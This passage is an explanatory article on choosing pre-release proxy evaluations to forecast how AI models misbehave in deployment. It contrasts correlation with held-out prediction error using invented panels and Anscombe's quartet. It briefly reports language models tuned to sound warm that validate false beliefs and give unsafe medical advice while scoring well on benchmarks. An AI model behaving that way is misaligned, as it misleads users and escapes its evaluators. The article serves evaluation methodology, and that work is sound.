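# Choosing proxy evaluations for deployment risk: correlation versus held-out prediction error

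## Proxies, outcomes and two ways to choose between proxies

A proxy evaluation is a measurement that a developer makes on an AI model before release to estimate how the model will behave in public use. Many proxies are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Some are simulated conversations. Developers need proxies because they cannot measure before release how often a model will deceive its users or help one of them plan an assault. Those rates depend on what millions of people ask the model once it is available.

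Proxies can fail to detect serious problems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between models' performance in pre-release tests and their behavior in the real world. It cites a study of language models tuned to sound warm. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

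A developer with several candidate proxies has to decide which to trust, and often the best evidence is how each proxy did on models already released. The developer can measure how strongly each proxy correlates with the actual outcomes, or how large its error is when used to predict the outcome for a held-out model. A panel of seven models is enough to show that these two measures can favor different proxies.

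### Seven models and two proxies

The outcome is the quantity one wants to know, here the number of times a released model misbehaves per 100,000 replies. A proxy is any measurement available before release that stands in for the outcome. The panel is the set of past models for which the developer has both numbers. This one is invented, with the models in order of release:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
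|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Proxy A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Proxy B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The usual measure of correlation is the Pearson correlation, r, a number from −1 to 1 that tells how closely the points lie to some straight line, whatever its slope or height. With x for the proxy, y for the outcome and a bar for an average over the panel, it is

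r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Proxy A comes out at 0.97 and proxy B at 0.95. A developer who chooses by correlation takes A.

On the day before the seventh release, the developer has proxy readings and incident rates for six earlier models, but only proxy readings for the model about to ship. Among the six, models with higher readings on A tended to have slightly fewer incidents (r = −0.33), and the best-fitting straight line is y = 2 − x/3. The seventh model reads 10 on A, so the line forecasts −1.3 incidents per 100,000 replies. For proxy B, the same six models fall exactly on the line y = x − 1. The seventh model reads 5 on B, so the forecast is 4.

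The actual outcome is 10. Both forecasts are poor, but B's is off by 6 and A's by more than 11. Worse, A's line predicts that the next model will be the safest in the panel, when it is actually the most harmful.

Most of the 0.97 correlation comes from the seventh model. The numerator of the formula adds up to 61.4 for proxy A, and the seventh model contributes 53.1 of that because its reading and its outcome are both far from the average (statisticians call the distance of a reading from the rest its leverage). In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) similarly warn that models affect r, as they define it, to different extents depending on the size of their scores. In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe built four small data sets, now known as Anscombe's quartet, to show how much a single correlation can hide.

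### From a fitted line to a held-out error

A proxy and its outcome are rarely on the same scale, so a forecast needs a line to convert one to the other. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. Challenging Prompts, one of the company's standard evaluations, consists of real user prompts that had previously drawn misbehavior from models. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7 percent of the relevant prompts, but in only 39 of every 100,000 replies in actual use, a rate roughly 150 times lower. The gap is expected because OpenAI picked the prompts for being hard, but the raw score can't be used directly as a forecast. To convert it, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehavior, using the logarithms of both rates for three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

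The standard recipe is the least-squares line, y = a + bx, with a and b set so that the squared vertical distances from the points to the line add up to as little as possible. The solution is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and a = ȳ − b·x̄

Fitting the line to all seven invented models gives y = 0.09 + 0.97x for proxy A and y = −5.5 + 2.875x for proxy B. The in-sample error is the line's error on the same models used to fit it. One common summary is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. It is 0.75 for proxy A and 0.98 for proxy B, so in-sample error also favors A. It has the same weakness as the correlation, because the seventh model has already pulled the line toward itself by the time its error is measured.

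Leave-one-out removes that advantage by predicting each of the seven models from a line fitted to the other six. Proxy A's predictions are off by 1.2, 1.2, 0.1, 0.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 11.3, for a root-mean-square error of 4.4. Proxy B's are off by 1 or 1.3 on the first six models and by 6 on the last, for a root-mean-square error of 2.5.

That reverses the choice, though B's lead depends on a single model, the seventh. When each of the first six models is left out in turn, A predicts slightly better (an error of 1.0 against 1.2), because the seventh model is still in the fit and pulls B's line away from the other six. If the developer had reason to treat the seventh model as an outlier and remove it from the panel, B would predict the remaining six without error and A would be useless.

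Proxy A's error of 4.4 is hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple forecast that a proxy must beat to be useful. The simplest baseline ignores the proxy and predicts the average outcome of the other models in the panel. Its error here is 3.5, so proxy A does worse than no proxy, despite its correlation of 0.97. Even if the developer replaces the impossible prediction of −1.3 with zero, A's error only falls to 3.9. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) includes this comparison in the score itself, a held-out R² that is one for perfect prediction and zero for a forecast no better than the average of the models used for fitting. By that definition, B scores 0.49 and A scores −0.55. Williams and colleagues compare their forecasts with a different baseline, the previous model's rate. In the invented panel, that baseline would have predicted 2 for the seventh model, which is still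 closer to the outcome than A's prediction.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| In-sample error | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Leave-one-out error (average-outcome baseline: 3.5) | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The Spearman rank correlation in the table is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, with tied values sharing their average rank. It measures only agreement in order, so the seventh model counts as highest, but how far it is above the others makes no difference. Proxy B puts the models in exactly the right order, while proxy A mixes up the order of the first six.

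Leave-one-out is one way to estimate held-out prediction error, which is the error on models that were not used to fit the line or to choose the proxy. The second condition is easy to forget. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used 80 proxy metrics to rank 18 language models on six reasoning benchmarks. When they picked the best single metric using the results from all six benchmarks, its average Spearman correlation was 0.62. When they picked it on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, the average was 0.54. These figures are correlations, and the held-out items are benchmarks rather than models, but prediction error is also understated when it is measured on the same models that were used to choose the proxy. B's 2.5 is therefore slightly optimistic too. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models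 can build good benchmarks, guards against this problem by reporting two agreement figures, one for models that the builder could query and one for comparisons involving at least one model that it could not.

### Four uses of a proxy

Developers use these numbers for several purposes, and the best way to choose a proxy may differ between them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) observe in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that safety scores now shape how people compare, release, audit and govern models. They draw on earlier work on measurement which holds that a score is valid only for a particular claim.

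The least demanding use of a proxy is ranking models by safety. Only the order matters, so a proxy that reads ten times too high for every model still ranks them correctly. Spearman correlation suits this use. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict how classifiers will perform on unfamiliar data, adopts it because in practice people mostly want to pick the best of several models. It avoids R² as its main measure partly because outliers easily sway it. Patel and colleagues also judge their rankings by Spearman correlation, reporting 0.81 for their best combination of metrics and 0.36 for the usual measure, a model's loss on general text. Getting the order right can still be difficult. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models on combinations of five benchmarks' prompts and scoring rules, the models at the extremes kept their places, but one finance model in the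 middle ranged over nine rank positions depending on the combination.

Forecasting a rate requires more than ranking models, because the proxy has to get the level right. A developer may need to know whether to expect 4 or 40 incidents per 100,000 replies to staff a response team or decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) study how to shrink large benchmarks to small subsets. Their main measure is mean absolute error, the average gap, across models, between the score on the subset and the score on the full benchmark. A subset that scored every model ten points too high would keep the models in the right order but have an error of ten points. Patel and colleagues switch from rank correlation to error when they move from ranking models to forecasting a model's accuracy later in training. The units also matter. In *How Should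 AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks and point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that reaches users, since hardly anyone has checked how the scale relates to harm.

A developer may also use a proxy to check whether a model exceeds a limit. Bengio and colleagues list two developers, xAI and Magic, whose safety frameworks set thresholds on benchmark scores and call for stronger measures when a model crosses them. The decision then depends on which side of the threshold a model falls, and a proxy's average error can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the developer of the seven invented models refuses to release anything with a forecast above 5 incidents. With either proxy, the line fitted to the first six models puts the seventh within the limit, so B's smaller error doesn't change the decision. If the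 limit were 3, the developer would block the model using B but release it using A. A limit, unlike a ranking, also depends on the absolute level of the scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied different benchmarks' scoring rules to the same model responses to the same prompts. One rule marked 97 percent of the responses unsafe and another about 12 percent, so a limit of 50 percent would give opposite verdicts on the same behavior.

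Finally, a developer can use a proxy as a training target, adjusting the model until its score improves. This changes the relation that the panel recorded. Yu and colleagues connect the fixed metrics of safety benchmarks with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Correlation and held-out error both describe how proxy and outcome moved together across past models. If nobody trained those models on the proxy, a developer can't use either statistic to predict what will happen when somebody does. The line through the first six invented models predicts that a model scoring 2 on proxy B misbehaves once per 100,000 replies. That prediction may not hold for a model trained until it scores 2, depending on what the training changed, so the developer would have to measure the outcome again.

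## Anscombe's quartet read as four panels of models

Anscombe, a professor at Yale, published the quartet in *Graphs in Statistical Analysis*, a short article in *The American Statistician*. He thought graphs got too little attention in textbooks and computer programs. His introduction, which Cherry reproduces in *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets*, lists three notions that statisticians picked up in their training: that calculations are exact and graphs are rough, that each kind of data has a single correct set of calculations, and that "performing intricate calculations is virtuous, whereas actually looking at the data is cheating".

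Anscombe wanted computers to produce both calculations and graphs. He argued that most statistical calculations rest on assumptions about the data and may mislead when those assumptions are false. A graph can show that an assumption is wrong, and how. A developer who judges a proxy by its correlation assumes that past models lie along a straight line with roughly even scatter around it.

### Four panels with one correlation

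Anscombe's data are fictitious and unrelated to AI, but the four sets work well as panels of eleven released models each. Each x is a model's score on a proxy, and each y is its number of incidents per 100,000 replies. The table takes its data from NIST's *An EDA/Graphics Example*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, and lists the models by proxy score. The first three sets have the same proxy scores.

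| Proxy, sets I–III | Outcome, set I | Outcome, set II | Outcome, set III | Proxy, set IV | Outcome, set IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 3.10 | 5.39 | 8 | 6.89 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 4.74 | 5.73 | 8 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 7.24 | 6.13 | 6.08 | 8 | 7.91 |
| 7 | 4.82 | 7.26 | 6.42 | 8 | 5.76 |
| 8 | 6.95 | 8.14 | 6.77 | 8 | 8.84 |
| 9 | 8.81 | 8.77 | 7.11 | 8 | 6.58 |
| 10 | 8.04 | 9.14 | 7.46 | 8 | 8.47 |
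| 11 | 8.33 | 9.26 | 7.81 | 8 | 5.56 |
| 12 | 10.84 | 9.13 | 8.15 | 8 | 7.71 |
| 13 | 7.58 | 8.74 | 12.74 | 8 | 7.04 |
| 14 | 9.96 | 8.10 | 8.84 | 19 | 12.50 |

In all four sets the average proxy score is 9, the average outcome is 7.5, the least-squares line is y = 3 + 0.5x, the in-sample error is 1.12 and the Pearson correlation is 0.816 (0.817 in set IV, because of rounding). A significance test doesn't distinguish the sets either. The full regression output in Rodríguez's *The Anscombe Datasets* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the slope in every set.

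The match is possible because a least-squares line uses very little of the data. As the textbook *Statistical Inference* (2016) points out, the line depends only on the two averages, the sum of squares Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² and the sum of products Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ). Here those two sums are 110 and 55, so the slope is 55/110 = 0.5 and the intercept is 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3. The correlation needs one more number, Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², which is about 41.25:

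r = 55 / √(110 × 41.25) = 0.816

Any two panels that share these five numbers also have the same fitted line, correlation and in-sample error, regardless of where the individual models fall.

In set I, which Rodríguez calls "pure error", the outcomes scatter around the line without any visible pattern. A developer could use y = 3 + 0.5x to forecast the next model and expect to miss by an incident or two. This is probably what most people imagine when they read that a proxy correlates at 0.82 with the outcome.

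In Set II, incidents follow a smooth curve, rising with the proxy score up to 11 and then falling. A developer who fits a curve instead of a line can predict the outcomes almost perfectly, so the proxy is far better than its correlation suggests. The straight line gets the direction wrong for the highest-scoring models, and it would predict a further rise for a model scoring 16 or 18.

In set III, ten models lie almost exactly on a line that is flatter than the fitted one, about y = 4 + 0.35x. The model that scores 13 has 12.74 incidents, while the line through the other ten predicts 8.5. When Cherry leaves that model out (using data that differ slightly in the second decimal), the squared correlation rises from 0.667 to 0.9996. For real data, Cherry advises finding out why the exception differs from the rest. A safety team has good reason to follow that advice, because the exception is the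 worst model in the panel and its proxy score did not indicate this.

In Set IV, ten models have the same proxy score of 8, but their outcomes range from 5.25 to 8.84 incidents. The eleventh scores 19 and has 12.5 incidents. A benchmark could produce this pattern if nearly every model gets the same result on it. The proxy has no predictive value among the ten models, and the whole correlation comes from the eleventh. NIST blames poor experimental design and describes the single distant point as "wagging the dog". But a developer can seldom design a panel and has to work with the scores the released models got.

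R-bloggers' *Why pictures are so important when modeling data?* shows output with correlations of 0.8164, 0.8162, 0.8163 and 0.8165 for sets I to IV. A developer who picked the highest correlation would choose set IV.

### Leave-one-out errors from a single fit

Leave-one-out seems to call for eleven separate fits per panel. For a least-squares line one fit is enough, given each model's leverage. The exact definition, which Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) derive in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, is

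hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xₖ − x̄)²

where n is the number of models and the sum runs over all of them. Leverage depends only on the proxy scores, so a developer can compute it before knowing any outcome. It lies between 1/n and 1. In the first three sets it is 0.09 for the model that scores 9, right at the average, and 0.32 for the models that score 4 and 14.

A model's leverage is how much the fitted line moves at that model's score when the model's outcome changes by one (*Linear Model and Extensions*, 2024). If a model has leverage 0.32 and its outcome rises by 1, the line rises by 0.32 at that model's score.

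The shortcut follows from this. Fit the line to ten models and forecast the eleventh. Call the leave-one-out error d, the actual outcome minus the forecast. Now imagine that the outcome had exactly equaled the forecast. Adding such a point to the panel would leave the line where it was, because the point already lies on it. Next, move the imaginary point to the actual outcome, a distance of d. The line follows by h × d, and what remains is the ordinary residual e, the gap between the outcome and the line fitted to all eleven models. So e = d − h × d, which gives

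leave-one-out error = residual / (1 − leverage)

The exception in set III has a residual of 3.24 and a leverage of 1/11 + 16/110 = 0.236, so its leave-one-out error should be 3.24/(1 − 0.236) = 4.24. A line fitted to the other ten models confirms this, since it predicts 8.50 and 12.74 − 8.50 = 4.24.

Statisticians have long used leave-one-out errors to choose between prediction rules. Hoaglin and Welsch mention a 1974 criterion called PRESS, the sum of the squares of these errors, and Purdue University's lecture notes *Multiple Regression* recommend models with a small PRESS when the aim is prediction. Choosing a proxy by its leave-one-out error on a fixed panel is the same procedure.

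The shortcut gives these errors for every model in the first three sets. A positive number means the model had more incidents than forecast.

| Proxy score | Leverage | Error, set I | Error, set II | Error, set III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | −1.1 | −2.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.13 | −1.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
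| 9 | 0.09 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| 11 | 0.13 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 13 | 0.24 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 | 0.32 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −1.7 |

The root-mean-square errors are 1.37 for set I, 1.48 for set II and 1.47 for set III. The average-outcome baseline has an error of 2.13 in each set, so all three proxies beat it by a similar margin.

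### One average, three patterns of error

A developer who had only those three averages would learn little more than the correlation already showed. The panels show a noisy line, a curve and a near-perfect line with one dangerous exception, yet their averages differ by less than a tenth.

The shortcut divides each residual by 1 − h, which for these eleven proxy scores means multiplying it by a factor that ranges only from 1.10 in the middle to 1.47 at the ends. All three sets have the same in-sample error of 1.12, so the leave-one-out error of each must be between 1.23 and 1.64, whatever pattern the residuals form.

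Leave-one-out made a much bigger difference in the invented panel of seven models because the seventh model has a leverage of 0.98 on proxy A. Its residual is only 0.23, but dividing that by 0.02, which is one minus the leverage, gives a held-out error of more than 11. Held-out error is therefore very good at exposing a line that depends on one distant model, but much less useful for telling apart panels whose scores are evenly spread, as they are in sets I to III.

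The individual errors do separate the three sets. In set I they change sign irregularly from one score to the next. In set II they form an arch, with forecasts too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle, because the forecasts come from a straight line fitted to a curve that bends downward. An analyst could tell from the column of errors, without a graph, that the line was the wrong shape.

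In set III the median absolute error is 0.6 and the largest is 4.2, compared with 1.1 and 2.5 in set I, and 1.0 and 2.8 in set II. The exception accounts for 76 percent of set III's total squared error. The root-mean-square error over the other ten models is 0.75, and most of that also comes from the exception. Ten of the eleven fits include it, and it tilts the line each time, so the other models' errors drift steadily from 0.6 at the bottom of the range to −1.7 at the top.

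Which proxy is best then depends on how the developer averages the errors. Set I is slightly ahead on root-mean-square error. On mean absolute error, which Ling and colleagues use for shrunken benchmarks, set III comes first with 0.92, followed by set I with 1.03 and set II with 1.23. The rankings differ because squaring gives the one large miss much more weight than taking absolute values does. Neither measure is wrong, but a developer who mainly fears an unexpectedly harmful model should probably look at the largest error before either average.

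The Spearman correlation separates the sets more clearly than the average error does. It can also be computed for set IV, where the leave-one-out error is undefined.

| | Set I | Set II | Set III | Set IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.817 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| In-sample error | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Leave-one-out error (average-outcome baseline: 2.13) | 1.37 | 1.48 | 1.47 | undefined |
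| Median leave-one-out error, ignoring signs | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | undefined |
| Largest leave-one-out error, ignoring signs | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | undefined |

Ranks are not the better summary. Set III has a Spearman correlation of 0.99 because the exception is only one place out of order, although it has about 50 percent more incidents than expected from the other models. Set II has the lowest Spearman correlation of the first three sets, but its proxy would give the most accurate forecasts of all if they were made with a curve.

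In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) adapted Anscombe's quartet to held-out error. They simulated 1,000 observations with three input variables and fitted a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. All four had an R² of 0.729 and a root-mean-square error of 0.354 on a separate test set, but they behave quite differently. The tree uses only the first variable, and its predictions level off at that variable's extremes, while the linear model's keep rising. The neural network's predictions both rise and fall across the range of the third variable, which is correlated with the other two but is not in the formula that generated the outcome.

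Biecek and colleagues tuned the settings and random seeds until the figures matched, so they constructed their example as deliberately as Anscombe did his. It applies directly to a developer who combines three proxies into one forecast. Four rules for combining the proxies could tie on held-out error and still give different forecasts for the next model, especially if that model has an unusual mix of scores.

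### A model without which there is no line

In set IV the average proxy score is 9, and the model that scores 19 is 10 above it. Its leverage is

1/11 + 10²/110 = 1/11 + 10/11 = 1

This model's leverage is exactly 1, the highest possible value. Hoaglin and Welsch explain that a least-squares fit always passes exactly through such a point, in effect using one parameter for that observation alone. The model's residual would therefore be zero whether it had caused 2 incidents or 200.

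The shortcut then gives zero divided by zero. Refitting without the extreme model also fails, because the ten remaining models all score 8 and a slope can't be estimated from a single proxy score. Any line that passes through their average outcome of 7.0 at that score fits them equally well. For the model that scores 19, a flat line forecasts 7 incidents and a line with slope 1 forecasts 18, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. *Linear Model and Extensions* accordingly states its leave-one-out formula only for leverage other than 1.

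Software may not make this obvious. In the R output in Duke University's *Anscombe Regression Example*, the median of the eleven residuals in set IV is about 10⁻¹⁶. This is the extreme model's residual, which would be exactly zero without rounding error. A program that then divided it by an equally tiny rounding error could print an ordinary-looking but meaningless number.

Dropping the undefined error is worse. Each of the ten models that score 8 has leverage 0.1, so their leave-one-out errors are easy to compute. The root-mean-square of those errors is 1.30, lower than in any other set. A script that skipped missing values without warning would therefore rank set IV first, as the fourth decimal of the correlation did. But those ten forecasts do not depend on the proxy. When the developer leaves out one of the ten models, its forecast is the average of the other nine, because the new line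 passes through that average at a score of 8.

The undefined result means that the developer has never observed how well the proxy predicts the outcome of a model whose score isn't 8, because the panel contains only one such model and the line can't be fitted without it. Cherry adds that nobody can know from only two distinct scores whether the relation between 8 and 19 is straight. The developer needs an outcome for at least one more model whose score isn't 8. A second model at 19 would give a first idea of how much outcomes vary among high-scoring models, and a model at 13 would test the line between 8 and 19.

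The seventh model on proxy A is a slightly milder case, because the first six scores vary just enough to determine a slope. A leverage very close to 1 is arguably more dangerous than a leverage of exactly 1, because the calculation runs without an error message.

### The Datasaurus dozen

Anscombe's four sets are small enough to invent by hand. In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017) showed how a computer can produce any number of such sets. They started from the Datasaurus, Alberto Cairo's data set whose points form a dinosaur, and made twelve others from it, including a star, a circle, a cross and several groups of parallel lines. All thirteen, known as the Datasaurus dozen, have the same averages, standard deviations and Pearson correlation (−0.06) to two decimal places.

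Their method starts from an existing data set because it is hard to build one with given statistics from scratch but easy to change one while preserving them. The program moves one or more points slightly in a random direction. It generally keeps the move if it brings the points closer to a target shape, and sometimes keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck, a technique called simulated annealing. Then it recalculates the statistics and discards any change that alters their first two decimals. In one example, 200,000 repetitions took about ten minutes on a laptop.

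The Datasaurus Dozen complements the quartet because its datasets all have a correlation close to zero (r = −0.06). A developer would normally discard a proxy with a correlation that low. But if past models' scores and outcomes formed an X when plotted, models with middling scores would have middling outcomes, and models with very low or very high scores would be either very safe or very harmful. The proxy couldn't predict which, but it would still identify the models that need the most caution.

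Switching to another statistic doesn't remove the problem. Matejka and Fitzmaurice also generated data sets that look just as different from one another but share their medians, their interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the values) and a Spearman correlation of 0.31. In another example, they rearranged a cloud of points with a Pearson correlation of 0.81 into several bands, so that the overall correlation stayed the same but the correlation within every band was negative. If each band were one developer's models, the proxy would be a fair guide to differences between developers but would tend to rank two versions of the same product in the wrong order.

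### Is the quartet too contrived to matter?

The obvious objection is that all these data sets are artificial. Nobody has shown that real panels of models look like set IV, let alone the dinosaur-shaped data set, and a developer might reasonably regard them as puzzles for students.

The objection is right about frequency, because the quartet is a counterexample and shows only what is possible. It refutes the claim that a correlation of 0.82 guarantees a useful forecast for the next model, but it can't be used to estimate how often a proxy with that correlation will fail. Matejka and Fitzmaurice print a second quartet with the same statistics as Anscombe's, in which all four sets are shapeless clouds. If the misses in real panels are independent random noise, most panels with r = 0.82 will look like those clouds or like set I, and the correlation will be a fair summary.

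The objection is weaker if it means that the examples require some rare numerical coincidence. Take the eleven proxy scores of sets I to III and the line y = 3 + 0.5x. Add any pattern of misses that averages zero, has no correlation with the proxy and has squares adding up to 13.75. The resulting panel will have a correlation of 0.816. With eleven models, those three conditions still leave eight numbers free. One pattern that satisfies them is a parabola:

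y = 3 + 0.5x − 0.1266 × [(x − 9)² − 10]

Matejka and Fitzmaurice note that nobody knows how Anscombe arrived at his numbers. However, this formula reproduces all eleven outcomes of set II to two decimals. Replacing the parabola with one large error, suitably adjusted, gives something like set III.

van Wageningen, Telea and Mchedlidze (2026), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs Made Simple and Fast by Linear Transformations*, make the same point for whole pictures. They worried that the elaborate earlier methods, such as simulated annealing, might give the impression that summary statistics are hard to fool. Their own method takes any target shape, stretches and shears it until its two variables are uncorrelated and have equal spread, and then stretches and shears it again to obtain the desired statistics. There is no search and the result is nearly instant. They call it "a trivial algebraic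 solution". A very high target correlation does squash the shape toward a line, so the freedom is greatest at moderate correlations.

How often real panels depart from set I depends on the AI models and their proxies, and can't be worked out by algebra. There are reasons to expect departures that aren't just noise. The warm-sounding language models that Bengio and colleagues describe have nearly the same benchmark scores as more reliable models but different outcomes. On a graph, the two groups would share a column, much like the ten models in set IV. One such finding doesn't establish a rate, but it does show that the pattern occurs outside textbooks.

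A developer with a large enough panel, say eleven models, can check for it in a few minutes by plotting the models and listing their leave-one-out errors. Williams and colleagues fitted each line for OpenAI's standard evaluation to three models, and with that few, neither step would help. If three models have different scores and don't lie exactly on a line, the two outer ones always fall on one side of the fitted line and the middle one on the other. A curve, an exception and noise all leave that pattern, so a developer can't tell from the panel which produced it.

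## When correlation and prediction error agree, and what correlation leaves out

Choosing the proxy with the strongest correlation has a sound mathematical basis. If a developer fits a least-squares line for each proxy, using the same past models and outcome, the proxy with the strongest correlation will also have the smallest in-sample error.

The proof starts from the residual of model i:

eᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ) − b(xᵢ − x̄)

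Squaring the residuals and adding them up over the panel gives

Σeᵢ² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² − 2b·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) + b²·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The least-squares slope b is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². With that value, the last two terms combine into one:

Σeᵢ² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² − [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)]² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

By the formula for r, the term after the minus sign equals r² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)². Dividing by the number of models leaves

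mean squared error = (1 − r²) × s²

Here s is the standard deviation of the outcomes, their root-mean-square distance from their average. It doesn't depend on the proxy scores, so it is the same for every candidate, and ranking candidates by r² gives the same order as ranking them by in-sample error. This is why proxy A beat proxy B on both measures in the panel of seven models. The sign of r makes no difference. If safer models score higher on a benchmark, its correlation with incidents is negative, and −0.9 is as good as 0.9 because the line just slopes downward.

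Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, use this identity to compare solar power forecasts. From r they calculate the error a forecast would have after the best possible linear correction. They call the resulting score "potential" because a forecast with a large bias can still score high. Similarly, a safety proxy's correlation describes how well the proxy could predict these particular outcomes after conversion with the best-fitting line. A developer can find that line only by knowing the outcomes.

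### Where the agreement ends

The proof relies on five conditions. If any of them fails, the two criteria can favor different proxies.

- The developer measures the error on the same models that determined the line. On unseen models a proxy can have the higher correlation and the larger error, as proxy A did.
- The developer converts the scores with a fitted line. Anyone who reads a raw score as a forecast also suffers from the proxy's errors of level and scale, which r ignores.
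- All the proxies share one panel. Across different panels, s differs as well as r.
- The developer only considers straight lines. With a curve, Anscombe's set II would have almost no error, although its correlation is just 0.816.
- The developer judges errors by their squares. On mean absolute error, Anscombe's set III beats set I at the same correlation.

Published correlations look comparable even when they come from different panels of models, so the difference is easy to overlook. Suppose one company reports r = 0.96 for its proxy and another reports r = 0.90 for a different proxy. Both measure outcomes in log10 units, where a difference of 1 is a factor of ten. If outcomes for the first company's models have a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical miss is 1.5 × √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.42, or a factor of 2.6. If the second company's models are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5,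 the typical miss is only 0.22, or a factor of 1.7, so its proxy made better forecasts despite the lower correlation.

The choice of loss can matter even with plenty of data. Mayer and Yang describe 32,400 ways of forecasting a solar plant's output, each tested over a full year. No single method was best on both squared and absolute error, and methods tuned for squared error produced too few very high and very low forecasts. A least-squares line has the same property, since the standard deviation of its fitted values is |r| times that of the outcomes, or 65 percent of it at r = 0.65. Such a line tends to underestimate incidents for the models that have the most, which are usually the ones that matter most.

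### How large an error a correlation allows

Taking the square root of the identity gives the typical miss in the units of the outcome:

root-mean-square error = s × √(1 − r²)

As r rises, the prediction error shrinks much more slowly than most people would guess. The last column of the table is calculated for outcomes with a standard deviation of one log10 unit.

| Pearson correlation | Typical miss, as a share of the outcomes' standard deviation | Typical miss as a factor |
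|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 7.3 |
| 0.816 | 58% | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 31% | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 14% | 1.4 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 therefore removes only 13 percent of the error a developer would make by predicting the average outcome for every model. Cutting that error in half takes a correlation of 0.87. A small increase in r reduces the remaining error much more when r is already high. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes two thirds of the remaining error, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 removes about 8 percent.

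Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, recall a comparison of two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.992. When the investigators connected the meters in series, so that both measured the same breath, the correlation rose to 0.996, which they called a material improvement. Bland and Altman took this as a sign that researchers needed to rethink what counts as a high correlation. Their view is consistent with the identity, because if the spread of the readings stayed the same, the increase of 0.004 meant that error fell by almost 30 percent.

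### Bias and slope

Suppose three models cause 10, 20 and 40 incidents per 100,000 replies, and a proxy estimates 1, 2 and 4. The proxy is always ten times too low, but its correlation with the outcome is exactly 1. Bland and Altman give the example of skinfold calipers, which measure a double layer of fat, so a researcher could record either the full reading or half of it. The two sets of records would have a correlation of 1, but researchers could not use them interchangeably in the same study.

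A developer with a panel can correct such a proxy by multiplying its readings by ten, as long as the proxy is wrong by the same factor for the next model. Fitting a correction requires past outcomes. Developers lack them for a kind of misbehavior that no earlier model showed, and outside auditors lack them because they generally can't see a company's production rates. Some proxies also aim to give the rate directly, without a fitted line, so any bias in them goes straight into the prediction error. For example, Williams and colleagues have a new model answer real conversations from an earlier deployment and use the resulting rate of misbehavior as the forecast.

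An invented panel shows how much of the error can escape r. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Outcome | 8 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Outcome divided by forecast | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.95, but every forecast is too low by a factor of two or four. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves a formula that splits the squared error of a raw forecast into three parts. With x for the forecast, y for the outcome and s for the standard deviation of each, it is

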